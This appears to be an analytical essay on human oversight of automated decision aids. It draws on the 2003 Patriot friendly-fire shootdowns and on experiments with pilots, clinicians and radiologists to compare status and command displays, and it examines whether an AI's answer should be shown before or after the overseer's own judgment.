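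*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed description of the screen. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for the night itself. They described a highly credible ballistic missile symbol, apparently tracked by several batteries, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery's own position. The speed, which could have distinguished a jet from a missile, was on a separate tab, and the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked it. Riggs doesn't give an exact decision time but says that seconds remained before the predicted impact.

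A battery about 100 miles farther south then saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. This is the closest either case comes to having a comparison group, and it suggests that the crew that fired lacked time to check, since the contrary evidence was available in the system. But the two crews differed in location and possibly in experience, and Riggs's sources aren't always reliable. The same article reports the Tornado's label as cruise missile in one place and ballistic missile in another, while the official British account gives it as anti-radiation missile.

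Investigators had used recordings to settle such questions in the Vincennes case, but they could not do so here because none of the battalion's data recorders were working. It is also uncertain whether the computer mislabeled the aircraft. In 2007 Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he described a false track created by electromagnetic interference. On the later account, no object existed where the screen showed a missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 by chance while searching for a target. If the same interference produced the track at both batteries, their agreement was little better evidence of a missile than a single report.

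Accounts also differ on who decided to fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, according to which an operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley describes no such approval, only the order to make the launchers ready. Central Command's statement that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status fits Hawley's version better, though it doesn't rule out the other. If Hawley is right, a better missile symbol would not have been enough, because the display also needed to make clear that "ready" meant "fire".

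### How many missile labels to expect to be false

The missiles the crews were looking for were very rare. UPI (2003) reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Department of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the campaign. The base rate, meaning how common missiles were before any radar evidence about a particular track, was therefore about one missile for every 4,600 sorties.

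Let *A* be the number of sorties and *f* the share of them that the computer labels as missiles. Let *M* be the number of real missiles and *h* the share of those that it labels correctly. Then

$$\text{share of missile labels that are false} = \frac{A f}{A f + M h}.$$

The true value of *f* is not public. Assume that the computer labels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile and gets every real missile right. It then produces 4.1 false labels and nine correct ones, and 4.1 out of 13.1 is about 31%. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate:

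| Assumed share of sorties labeled as missiles | False labels expected | Correct labels | Share of missile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

In the middle row, the computer classifies 99.99% of aircraft correctly, but nearly a third of its missile symbols are wrong. A soldier who knows only the first figure will trust the symbol far too much. The symbol also looks the same on a quiet night with hundreds of friendly jets overhead as it does in a heavy missile attack, when nearly every missile symbol might be right.

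The calculation simplifies the real situation, mostly in ways that make it look better than it was. Several batteries could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 Patriot units could make millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even an error rate of one in a million per observation could produce a few false labels. False tracks from interference would add more. The nine attacks were all by ballistic missiles. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every anti-radiation missile label, including the Tornado's, was false, however rarely the computer made the mistake.

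A crew may be right to fire even if a missile label has a 31% chance of being wrong. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. On the assumed figures, a missile label is 2.2 times as likely to be right as wrong, so firing causes less expected harm unless hitting a friendly aircraft is more than 2.2 times as bad as letting a missile through. The base rate is still a reason to use any remaining seconds to check evidence such as speed, and to display that evidence so the crew doesn't have to search for it.

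### What the crews had learned to expect

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot crews had come to trust the machine so absolutely. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched training. American Patriot units had carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. That rate can't be compared directly with the share of false labels calculated above, because it counts only engagements and crews saw many false labels on which they never fired.

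According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the faults in later software, and information about them did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. The organization's culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticized training that relied on rote drills, and Hawley adds that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

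New warnings also failed to spread. According to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, false missile tracks had appeared at a Patriot unit in Jordan before the invasion, but units in Kuwait had not heard about them. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers focus on a ballistic missile symbol until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterward that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

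Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. His analysis is therefore well informed, but he already had an explanation when he began to investigate. His team's diagram of causes, from design decisions to biased operators, was meant to explain the general situation and did not test which cause mattered most. Even so, it is hard to see how crews could have known when to doubt a label, since nobody had told them how it could go wrong.

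### How much was due to the display

The display probably played a small part in the loss of the Tornado. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, according to the British board, and tighter criteria might have done so too. Loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the power failure had left that part of the Tornado's equipment working. The board also blamed the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the training and the flight routes, which planners had drawn without considering the Patriot batteries. A screen that listed the reasons for the label, including "no IFF reply", might have prompted the Patriot crew to question it, but poor communications would have left them few people to ask.

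Presentation mattered more in the F/A-18 case. The speed was on another tab, the reports from the two batteries looked like independent confirmation, and the wording of the order to make launchers ready did not make its consequence clear. Putting the speed beside the symbol would have fixed only the first problem, and a false track might have carried a false speed. Doctrine and training also determined whether a soldier would read the speed as a reason to wait. Riggs reports that the next day the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to shoot. The equipment had not changed, but the officers no longer trusted it and held their fire. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were also less believable than one.

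The Defense Science Board divided the blame similarly, naming three shortfalls: IFF that performed "very poorly", as it already had in exercises; weak links between air-defense systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone"; and an operating philosophy, displays and software suited to heavy missile attacks rather than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and it did not treat Patriot as a general failure.

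### Recommendations and later changes

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the shared air picture, and giving operators more oversight and control of major actions. In an extract that Hawley quotes, it also asked for training on confusing scenarios that included surprises. The British board's reviewer wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

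The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to obtain permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Army later tested new software and a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, meant to replace the two-person crew that conducted engagements from a van. In the 2006 test, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them far too often. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and crews still moved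 on before becoming truly proficient.

Under the U.S. Army's air and missile defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), Patriot crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. They typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the system labels it correctly. In both fatal shootdowns in 2003, the Patriot crews saw missile symbols, so such a rule would not have protected either aircrew. The manual is also inconsistent about automatic mode. One passage requires an operator to validate engagements, while another describes only the ability to override them.

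Other changes in the manual more directly address the causes of the Tornado shootdown. Operators can define some of the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and should do so during planning, so they can fit the criteria to the enemy they face. The Army also warns that an isolated Patriot battery without extra communications equipment has a higher risk of fratricide.

Navy crews using different equipment made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The strike group had falsely identified a friendly track as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the investigation recorded outdated IFF information and missing IFF displays, and that the sailors on watch did not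 clearly understand which identification functions were working.

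## Telling overseers what to do, or showing them the state of things

The missile symbol on a Patriot screen showed that the computer had classified an object as a missile. It did not order the crew to fire, although the rules of engagement came close to doing so. Human-factors researchers call this kind of screen a status display, which shows the state of things and leaves the choice of action to the person. A command display tells the person what to do but, according to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, does not give the reasons. A third kind of display lists the evidence for and against a conclusion and leaves the overseer to decide both what to conclude and what to do.

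### The work that each form leaves

Suppose an airliner is approaching an airport through freezing cloud and ice has built up on its tail. With the flaps down, an iced tail can stall and pitch the nose down, and the pilot should raise the flaps and pull back on the controls. If iced wings stall instead, the pilot should do nearly the opposite: lower the nose and add power. An icing aid could display "Raise flaps" or "Ice on tail". It could also list the signs: the nose dropped when the flaps came down, which suggests the tail, but the whole airframe is shaking, which suggests the wings.

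A pilot who sees "Raise flaps" only has to decide whether to comply. Checking the command is harder, because the pilot must work out which diagnosis would justify it and then look for signs of that diagnosis. Hutchins and colleagues, drawing on work by Andre and Wickens, describe this as working backward from a response to an interpretation. They also cite Crocoll and Coury's 1990 work on aircraft identification, which holds that people making such grave decisions must be able to verify a recommended action. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) proposes an aid that helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight, so that they would already be thinking about the situation if it recommended something in an emergency.

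"Ice on tail" leaves the pilot to choose the response. The pilot may choose badly, but may also notice while choosing that the diagnosis doesn't match how the aircraft is handling. The list takes longest to use, and it is the only one of the three that shows the conflicting sign.

A command can also be wrong in more ways than a status report, because the aid must judge both what is happening and what to do about it. If the aid diagnoses the icing correctly 95% of the time and picks the right action for 95% of its correct diagnoses, its status reports are right 95% of the time but its commands only about 90%. A list of evidence can mislead because several items may come from one faulty sensor, just as the Tornado's missing IFF reply was already part of the missile label that it seemed to confirm.

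### Pilots with a faulty aid

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested status and command displays for icing. Nine pilots used a status display, nine used a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

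Accurate information improved the pilots' handling of the ice with both status and command displays. Inaccurate information of either kind made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. A pilot who believes a false "Ice on tail" status can carry out the tail procedure perfectly and still make things worse.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is stricter than necessary. If a command display speeds up every correct response and misleads pilots once in 100,000 approaches, it could still prevent more accidents than it causes.

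Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, looked more closely at how people come to accept poor advice. Thirty airline pilots had to reroute flights around bad weather in four cases, using one of three versions of a planning program:

- Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
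- Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- Ten had both tools and saw a route from the computer as soon as the case began.

The suggestion was milder than a command because the experimenters told pilots they could accept it, keep the original plan or make their own.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first route was poor because it ran between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, where such storms can grow quickly and merge. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not allow for that possibility. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With such small groups, the difference between one and four could easily be chance (an exact test gives *p* = 0.30), but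 the recordings of pilots thinking aloud provide information that the counts do not.

Pilots who accepted the poor route had generally considered others. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several pilots in the automatic group drew a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence on its last third. They then accepted the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterward that he preferred the western route.

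The first case suggests why sketching helped. To draw a route leg by leg, pilots had to zoom in on a waypoint close to the storm, where they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider detour than the computer's. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 took the computer's route, usually after viewing it on a national map where it looked fine. That route was reasonable, but the same habit of not questioning the forecast did harm in the third case.

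Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to guide design. As a remedy, they proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### The same biased advice as an instruction or a flag

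The flight-planning versions differed in the tools they gave pilots as well as in the form of the advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, changed much less. In their study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The experimenters randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

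Some participants had no AI advice. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version treated the groups alike. Adam and colleagues had biased the other with 2,000 short example sentences, and it recommended the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. In half of the advice conditions, participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". In the other half, they saw a flag when the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and no flag when the instruction would have recommended medical help.

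Both clinicians and non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men when given biased instructions, but not when given biased flags or no advice. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%.

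A second analysis measured how much a recommendation or flag for the police raised the odds that participants would call them:

| Odds ratio for calling the police | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The difference between instructions and flags is clearer here than in the disparities. For clinicians with the biased model, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.81 to 4.40 for instructions and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags, which do not overlap. The intervals for racial disparity do overlap, so it is less certain that flags reduced that disparity.

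The flags protected non-experts partly by having little influence on them. An unbiased flag raised their odds of calling the police by 18%, which was not statistically significant, so using flags also removed most of the unbiased model's influence. Clinicians responded to the unbiased flags but not to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls. The experiment had no correct answer for each call, so it measured unequal treatment and adherence to the model, not how often people made the right decision.

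GPT-2 dates from 2019, and no published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a randomized experiment with 400 people in which one version of a language model's advice implied the answer without stating it. That experiment varied whether people saw an answer, whereas Adam and colleagues varied whether the advice named an action. Better models should give biased advice less often, but that improvement wouldn't show how people respond to the bad advice that remains.

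### Evidence without a recommendation

Some researchers would remove the recommendation altogether. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a display of evidence with members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For a hypothesis *h*, such as "high price", and a feature *x*, such as the age of the house, the display used the weight of evidence:

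$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

If 60% of high-priced houses are new but only 20% of the others are, newness is three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of a high price. A feature that is less common among high-priced houses has a negative weight and counts against a high price. If the program assumes that the features are independent, it can add their weights to get a total for each price range.

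One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The third group judged prices more accurately than the other two. It over-relied on the AI less than the first group did, but under-relied on it slightly more. Its members' written reasons drew more on the displayed evidence and less on their own knowledge of houses. Drawing on the displayed evidence is useful when that evidence is sound, but when it isn't, an overseer's own knowledge may be the only independent check.

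The weight of evidence also leaves out the base rate. This did no harm in the housing experiment because the data had equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, there was about one missile for every 4,600 sorties, so even if a missile were 100 times as likely as an aircraft to produce a given radar sign, the odds after seeing that sign would still be about 46 to 1 against a missile. A display that showed the sign as strong evidence would need to show the base rate next to it.

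*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement from the same general approach. Its program showed evidence for and against each option only if people asked for it, and they made little use of it. Having to ask may explain the different result, although the experiments also differed in other ways. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a recommendation because it is easier.

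In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Letting people explore alternative interpretations as well as see a recommendation did not undo the recommendation's effect. They still needed less evidence before declaring a theme present than people without AI did. Their criterion was 0.21 lower, compared with 0.19 lower for those who saw only the recommendation.

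### The Navy's decision aid after Vincennes

The U.S. Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program was the most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into a working display. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), two opposite mistakes prompted the program. The captain of USS Vincennes fired on an airliner, and the captain of USS Stark held fire against an approaching aircraft that then attacked. An aid that merely made officers slower to shoot would have addressed only the first mistake.

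Officers judge an approaching aircraft from about a dozen variables, few of which are decisive alone. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of altitude. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly between the two. Flight 655 was at about 12,400 feet when the captain turned the firing key. The trend in a reading can be more informative than its current value.

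In early simulator tests with existing equipment, experienced officers made several of the errors suspected on Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that they mixed up track numbers, recalled climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

The prototype was for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who advises on and directs the fighting. Its track history plotted a selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, and showed the aircraft's past path and the range of both sides' weapons. An officer could see a climb as a rising line without remembering earlier altitudes. A revised version added an arrow beside the altitude to show whether it was rising, steady or falling.

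Another panel, the "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against regarding the aircraft as a threat or as harmless, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check. The designers hoped that seeing the gaps in the evidence would make officers less likely to settle on an early explanation.

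Hutchins and colleagues classed all the panels as status displays, but some also contained commands. One panel showed each planned action, such as jamming an aircraft's radar, as a bar running from the earliest to the latest distance at which it would work. A moving pointer marked the aircraft's current distance, so officers saw the suggested action and a reason for its timing together. The prototype also displayed its own assessment of whether an aircraft was a threat.

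Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight experienced command teams in a simulator. Each team handled two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships at the early and middle checks, but not at the late one, when the important ones may have become obvious. They also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time. Teams requested and relayed less basic data by voice when they had the prototype, which might have relieved a voice circuit as crowded as the one on Vincennes.

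The prototype did not change how often teams warned approaching aircraft or illuminated them with radar. Some of the experts who scored the tests thought that holding back could show good judgment, because such actions can provoke. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype in 66% of checks. The officers mostly used the upper panels, which included the track history and the planned actions, and consulted the list of evidence less. They rated that list as helpful when data conflicted and they had time to read it.

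The tests could not separate the effects of the prototype's panels, so these results support only the prototype as a whole. Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, or describe any trials in which the aid gave a deliberately wrong verdict. The officers' belief that the aid would help them avoid such shootings is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what they would do, as the pilots who overestimated their own checking of fire warnings showed. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a larger comparison of eight six-person teams with the aid and new training against eight with neither. That design could show whether the combination worked, but not how much of any gain came from the display.

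### When a command is worth the risk

The second flight-planning case shows an advantage of commands and recommendations. Pilots could go north or south around a line of thunderstorms, and the raw information was available to all of them. The storm at the southern end looked smaller, but headwinds made that route about eight minutes slower, and it used 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, three of them without checking the winds. Of the 20 who could get the computer's suggestion, only one did not go north.

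Commands also help when people must act together or within seconds. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. If each crew saw only the other aircraft's position, both might climb.

Whether to use a command or a status display depends on how often the system is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *r* be the share of outputs that are correct, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate. Let *L* be the cost of acting on a wrong output and *K* the cost of rejecting a correct one. Leaving aside the overseer's time,

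$$\text{expected cost per output} = (1-r)\,o\,L + r\,u\,K.$$

The status display is cheaper when

$$\frac{L}{K} > \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{u_{\text{status}} - u_{\text{command}}}{o_{\text{command}} - o_{\text{status}}}.$$

A hypothetical example assumes, for simplicity, that commands and status displays are equally accurate. Overseers accept 60% of wrong commands and reject 2% of correct ones. With a status display, they act on 35% of wrong reports and fail to act on 7% of correct ones.

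| System accuracy | Wrong actions prevented by the status display, per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs lost through it, per 1,000 | Status display is cheaper if a wrong action costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 45 | 1.8 times a lost correct output |
| 99% | 2.5 | 49.5 | 20 times |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 50 | 200 times |

A system that is right 99% of the time could reasonably command a pilot to make a small detour, since an unnecessary detour wastes only a little fuel. It should not command the pilot to shut down an engine if a wrong shutdown would be 50 times as harmful as a delayed correct one. The same system can therefore need to give commands for some actions and only show the state of things for others. The risk of irreversible harm is not enough to decide between the two, because rejecting a correct output can also cause irreversible harm, as when a Patriot crew ignores a real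 missile.

Extra reading time raises the break-even ratio. If each status report takes extra time worth 1% of *K*, the ratio at 99% accuracy rises from about 20 to about 24. A hard deadline raises it much more. If officers have ten seconds but need twelve to interpret a status display, they don't act on any reports, wrong or correct. With the same command figures and 99% accuracy, the status display is then the better choice only if a wrong action does more than 160 times as much harm as a missed correct one.

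The rates in the example are fixed, but real rates change with the system. Overseers tend to check less as a system's record improves, and the drop in checking may differ between the two displays. A designer who measures *o* and *u* on a test set where a third of the outputs are wrong can't assume the same rates will hold when only one in a thousand is wrong.

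## Whether the machine's answer comes before the overseer's own

A status or command display can appear before or after the overseer forms an opinion. In a one-step workflow, the overseer sees the evidence and the system's answer together. In a two-step workflow, the overseer records a judgment, then sees the system's answer and may revise that judgment.

When the answer is a number, a weight *w* can express how far the advice moved it:

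$$\text{final answer} = (1-w) \times \text{own answer} + w \times \text{advice}.$$

Suppose a pathologist would estimate that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, and an AI estimates 50%. If the pathologist reports 40%, *w*, the weight given to the AI's estimate, is 0.5. In a one-step workflow, the pathologist sees the AI's estimate from the start and may never arrive at 30%. Instead, the pathologist may anchor on 50% and adjust down only to the first figure that looks plausible. In a two-step workflow, the pathologist makes an estimate before seeing the AI's. That 30% can then become the anchor, and the final answer may stay near it even if the AI is right.

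In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated tumor cell percentages once alone and once with AI support. The support improved their estimates overall, but they abandoned correct independent judgments after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it made the experts give more weight to the AI's estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

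Advice can also stop people from admitting doubt. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%.

Reluctance to revise has a different cause, which is confidence in one's first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance to 37%. The analysis controlled for whether the AI and the person were right, so correctness doesn't explain why confident people kept their answers more often.

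### The same evidence in a different order

The order of the evidence can affect a judgment even if nobody gives advice. In principle it should not, because weights of evidence like those in the housing experiment add up to the same total in any order. Suppose an officer is judging whether an aircraft is hostile. The aircraft is flying in a safe return corridor, which has a weight of −2, but it does not answer an IFF query, which has a weight of +1.5. The total is −0.5 whichever fact the officer learns first.

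Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick studied whether the order of information affects Patriot officers' judgments, beginning with *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992). Officers in the simulators at Fort Bliss received the same information in different sequences. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports that under certain conditions the sequence changed both how officers identified aircraft and whether they engaged them.

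*Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman's summary of the research, reports that the direction of the effect depended on whether officers could explain away the latest information. They gave more weight to the earlier information when they could (a primacy effect) and to the latest information when they couldn't (a recency effect). In the example, an officer who has already seen the aircraft in the corridor might blame the missing reply on a broken transponder. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation if the aircraft started jamming the battery's radar.

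The order effect appeared in two-person teams as well as individuals, so it is doubtful that adding a colleague who has seen the same sequence would help. Adelman's summary gives no effect sizes, and the effect appeared only under certain conditions, so we cannot tell from it how often order would change a real engagement. Still, the finding suggests that showing a label early carries a risk, because an officer who has accepted "missile" may dismiss a low speed as a bad reading.

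Showing people all the evidence at once does not prevent errors either. Elliott (1996), in *Effect of Simultaneous Versus Sequential Display of Visual Information on Decision Accuracy*, had people judge threats using nine cues, such as an object's size, speed and direction. People who saw the cues one after another gave too much weight to the early ones. Those who saw them together answered faster but made more errors by averaging cues they should not have averaged. People who saw the cues one at a time were more accurate under the most favorable conditions but less accurate under the most degraded ones, when time was short and the cues were ambiguous or conflicting.

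### Radiologists who went first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on each X-ray as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in every finding from the start, with a red triangle beside any rated 60% or higher. The other eight saw this information only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

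| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The triangle itself influenced radiologists, as the green label did in the bank example. After controlling for the AI's confidence, crossing the 60% threshold raised the chance that a radiologist would mark a finding present by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group. The one-step group's extra agreement with the flags came mostly from findings not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the two groups followed the flags about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps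 because radiologists examined those findings more carefully whatever the AI indicated.

On the clearer findings, seeing the AI's answer at once raised radiologists' accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the one-step workflow produces more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If accuracy is the only measure, better models therefore strengthen the case for showing the answer early. But the four-point loss is uncertain because the study had so few radiologists. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present. A person who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group.

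The two-step group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers, and revised about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Much of the advice it did not follow was good. Its final answers still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and because each finding was either present or absent, exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The radiologists were wrong on 10% of all findings and the AI on 6%. Since these rates differ by 4 points and the errors made by only one side total 11%, the radiologists alone were wrong on about 7.5% of findings and the AI alone on about 3.5%. The AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. However, a finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it, and the panel members often disagreed, so some of the advice was debatable.

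Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they marked something the AI had not flagged (11% of such findings, against 6% in the two-step group). Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that the one-step group considered the AI's advice more seriously. A two-step workflow can protect the overseer's first judgment so well that the overseer hardly uses the AI's advice.

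### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of forcing people to engage with a problem, including having them answer before they saw the AI's advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognize the right ingredient. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice.

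| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient | Advice at once | Forced engagement | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the correct ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forced engagement recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

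Across all meals, people chose the correct ingredient about equally often with forced engagement (57%) and with immediate advice (56%). Since forced engagement helped when the advice was bad, it must have hurt when the advice was good, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If these rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forced engagement would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. It would then be worthwhile only if a mistake after bad advice did at least about five times as much harm as a mistake after good advice.

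The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among them, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite bad advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Mammograms with altered advice

The results of a 2026 mammography study are less favorable to judging first. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three phases between March and June 2024, first unaided, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and heatmaps. Heatmaps are colored overlays that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. At least a month separated the phases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

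The AI rated each examination on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without telling the radiologists, the investigators moved 30% of the ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. This produced 60 altered examinations and 360 readings of them in each AI phase. The advice came before the radiologist's decision in half of these readings and after it in the other half.

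| Altered advice | AI advice alone | AI advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first: radiologist followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice second: radiologist changed a correct reading to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

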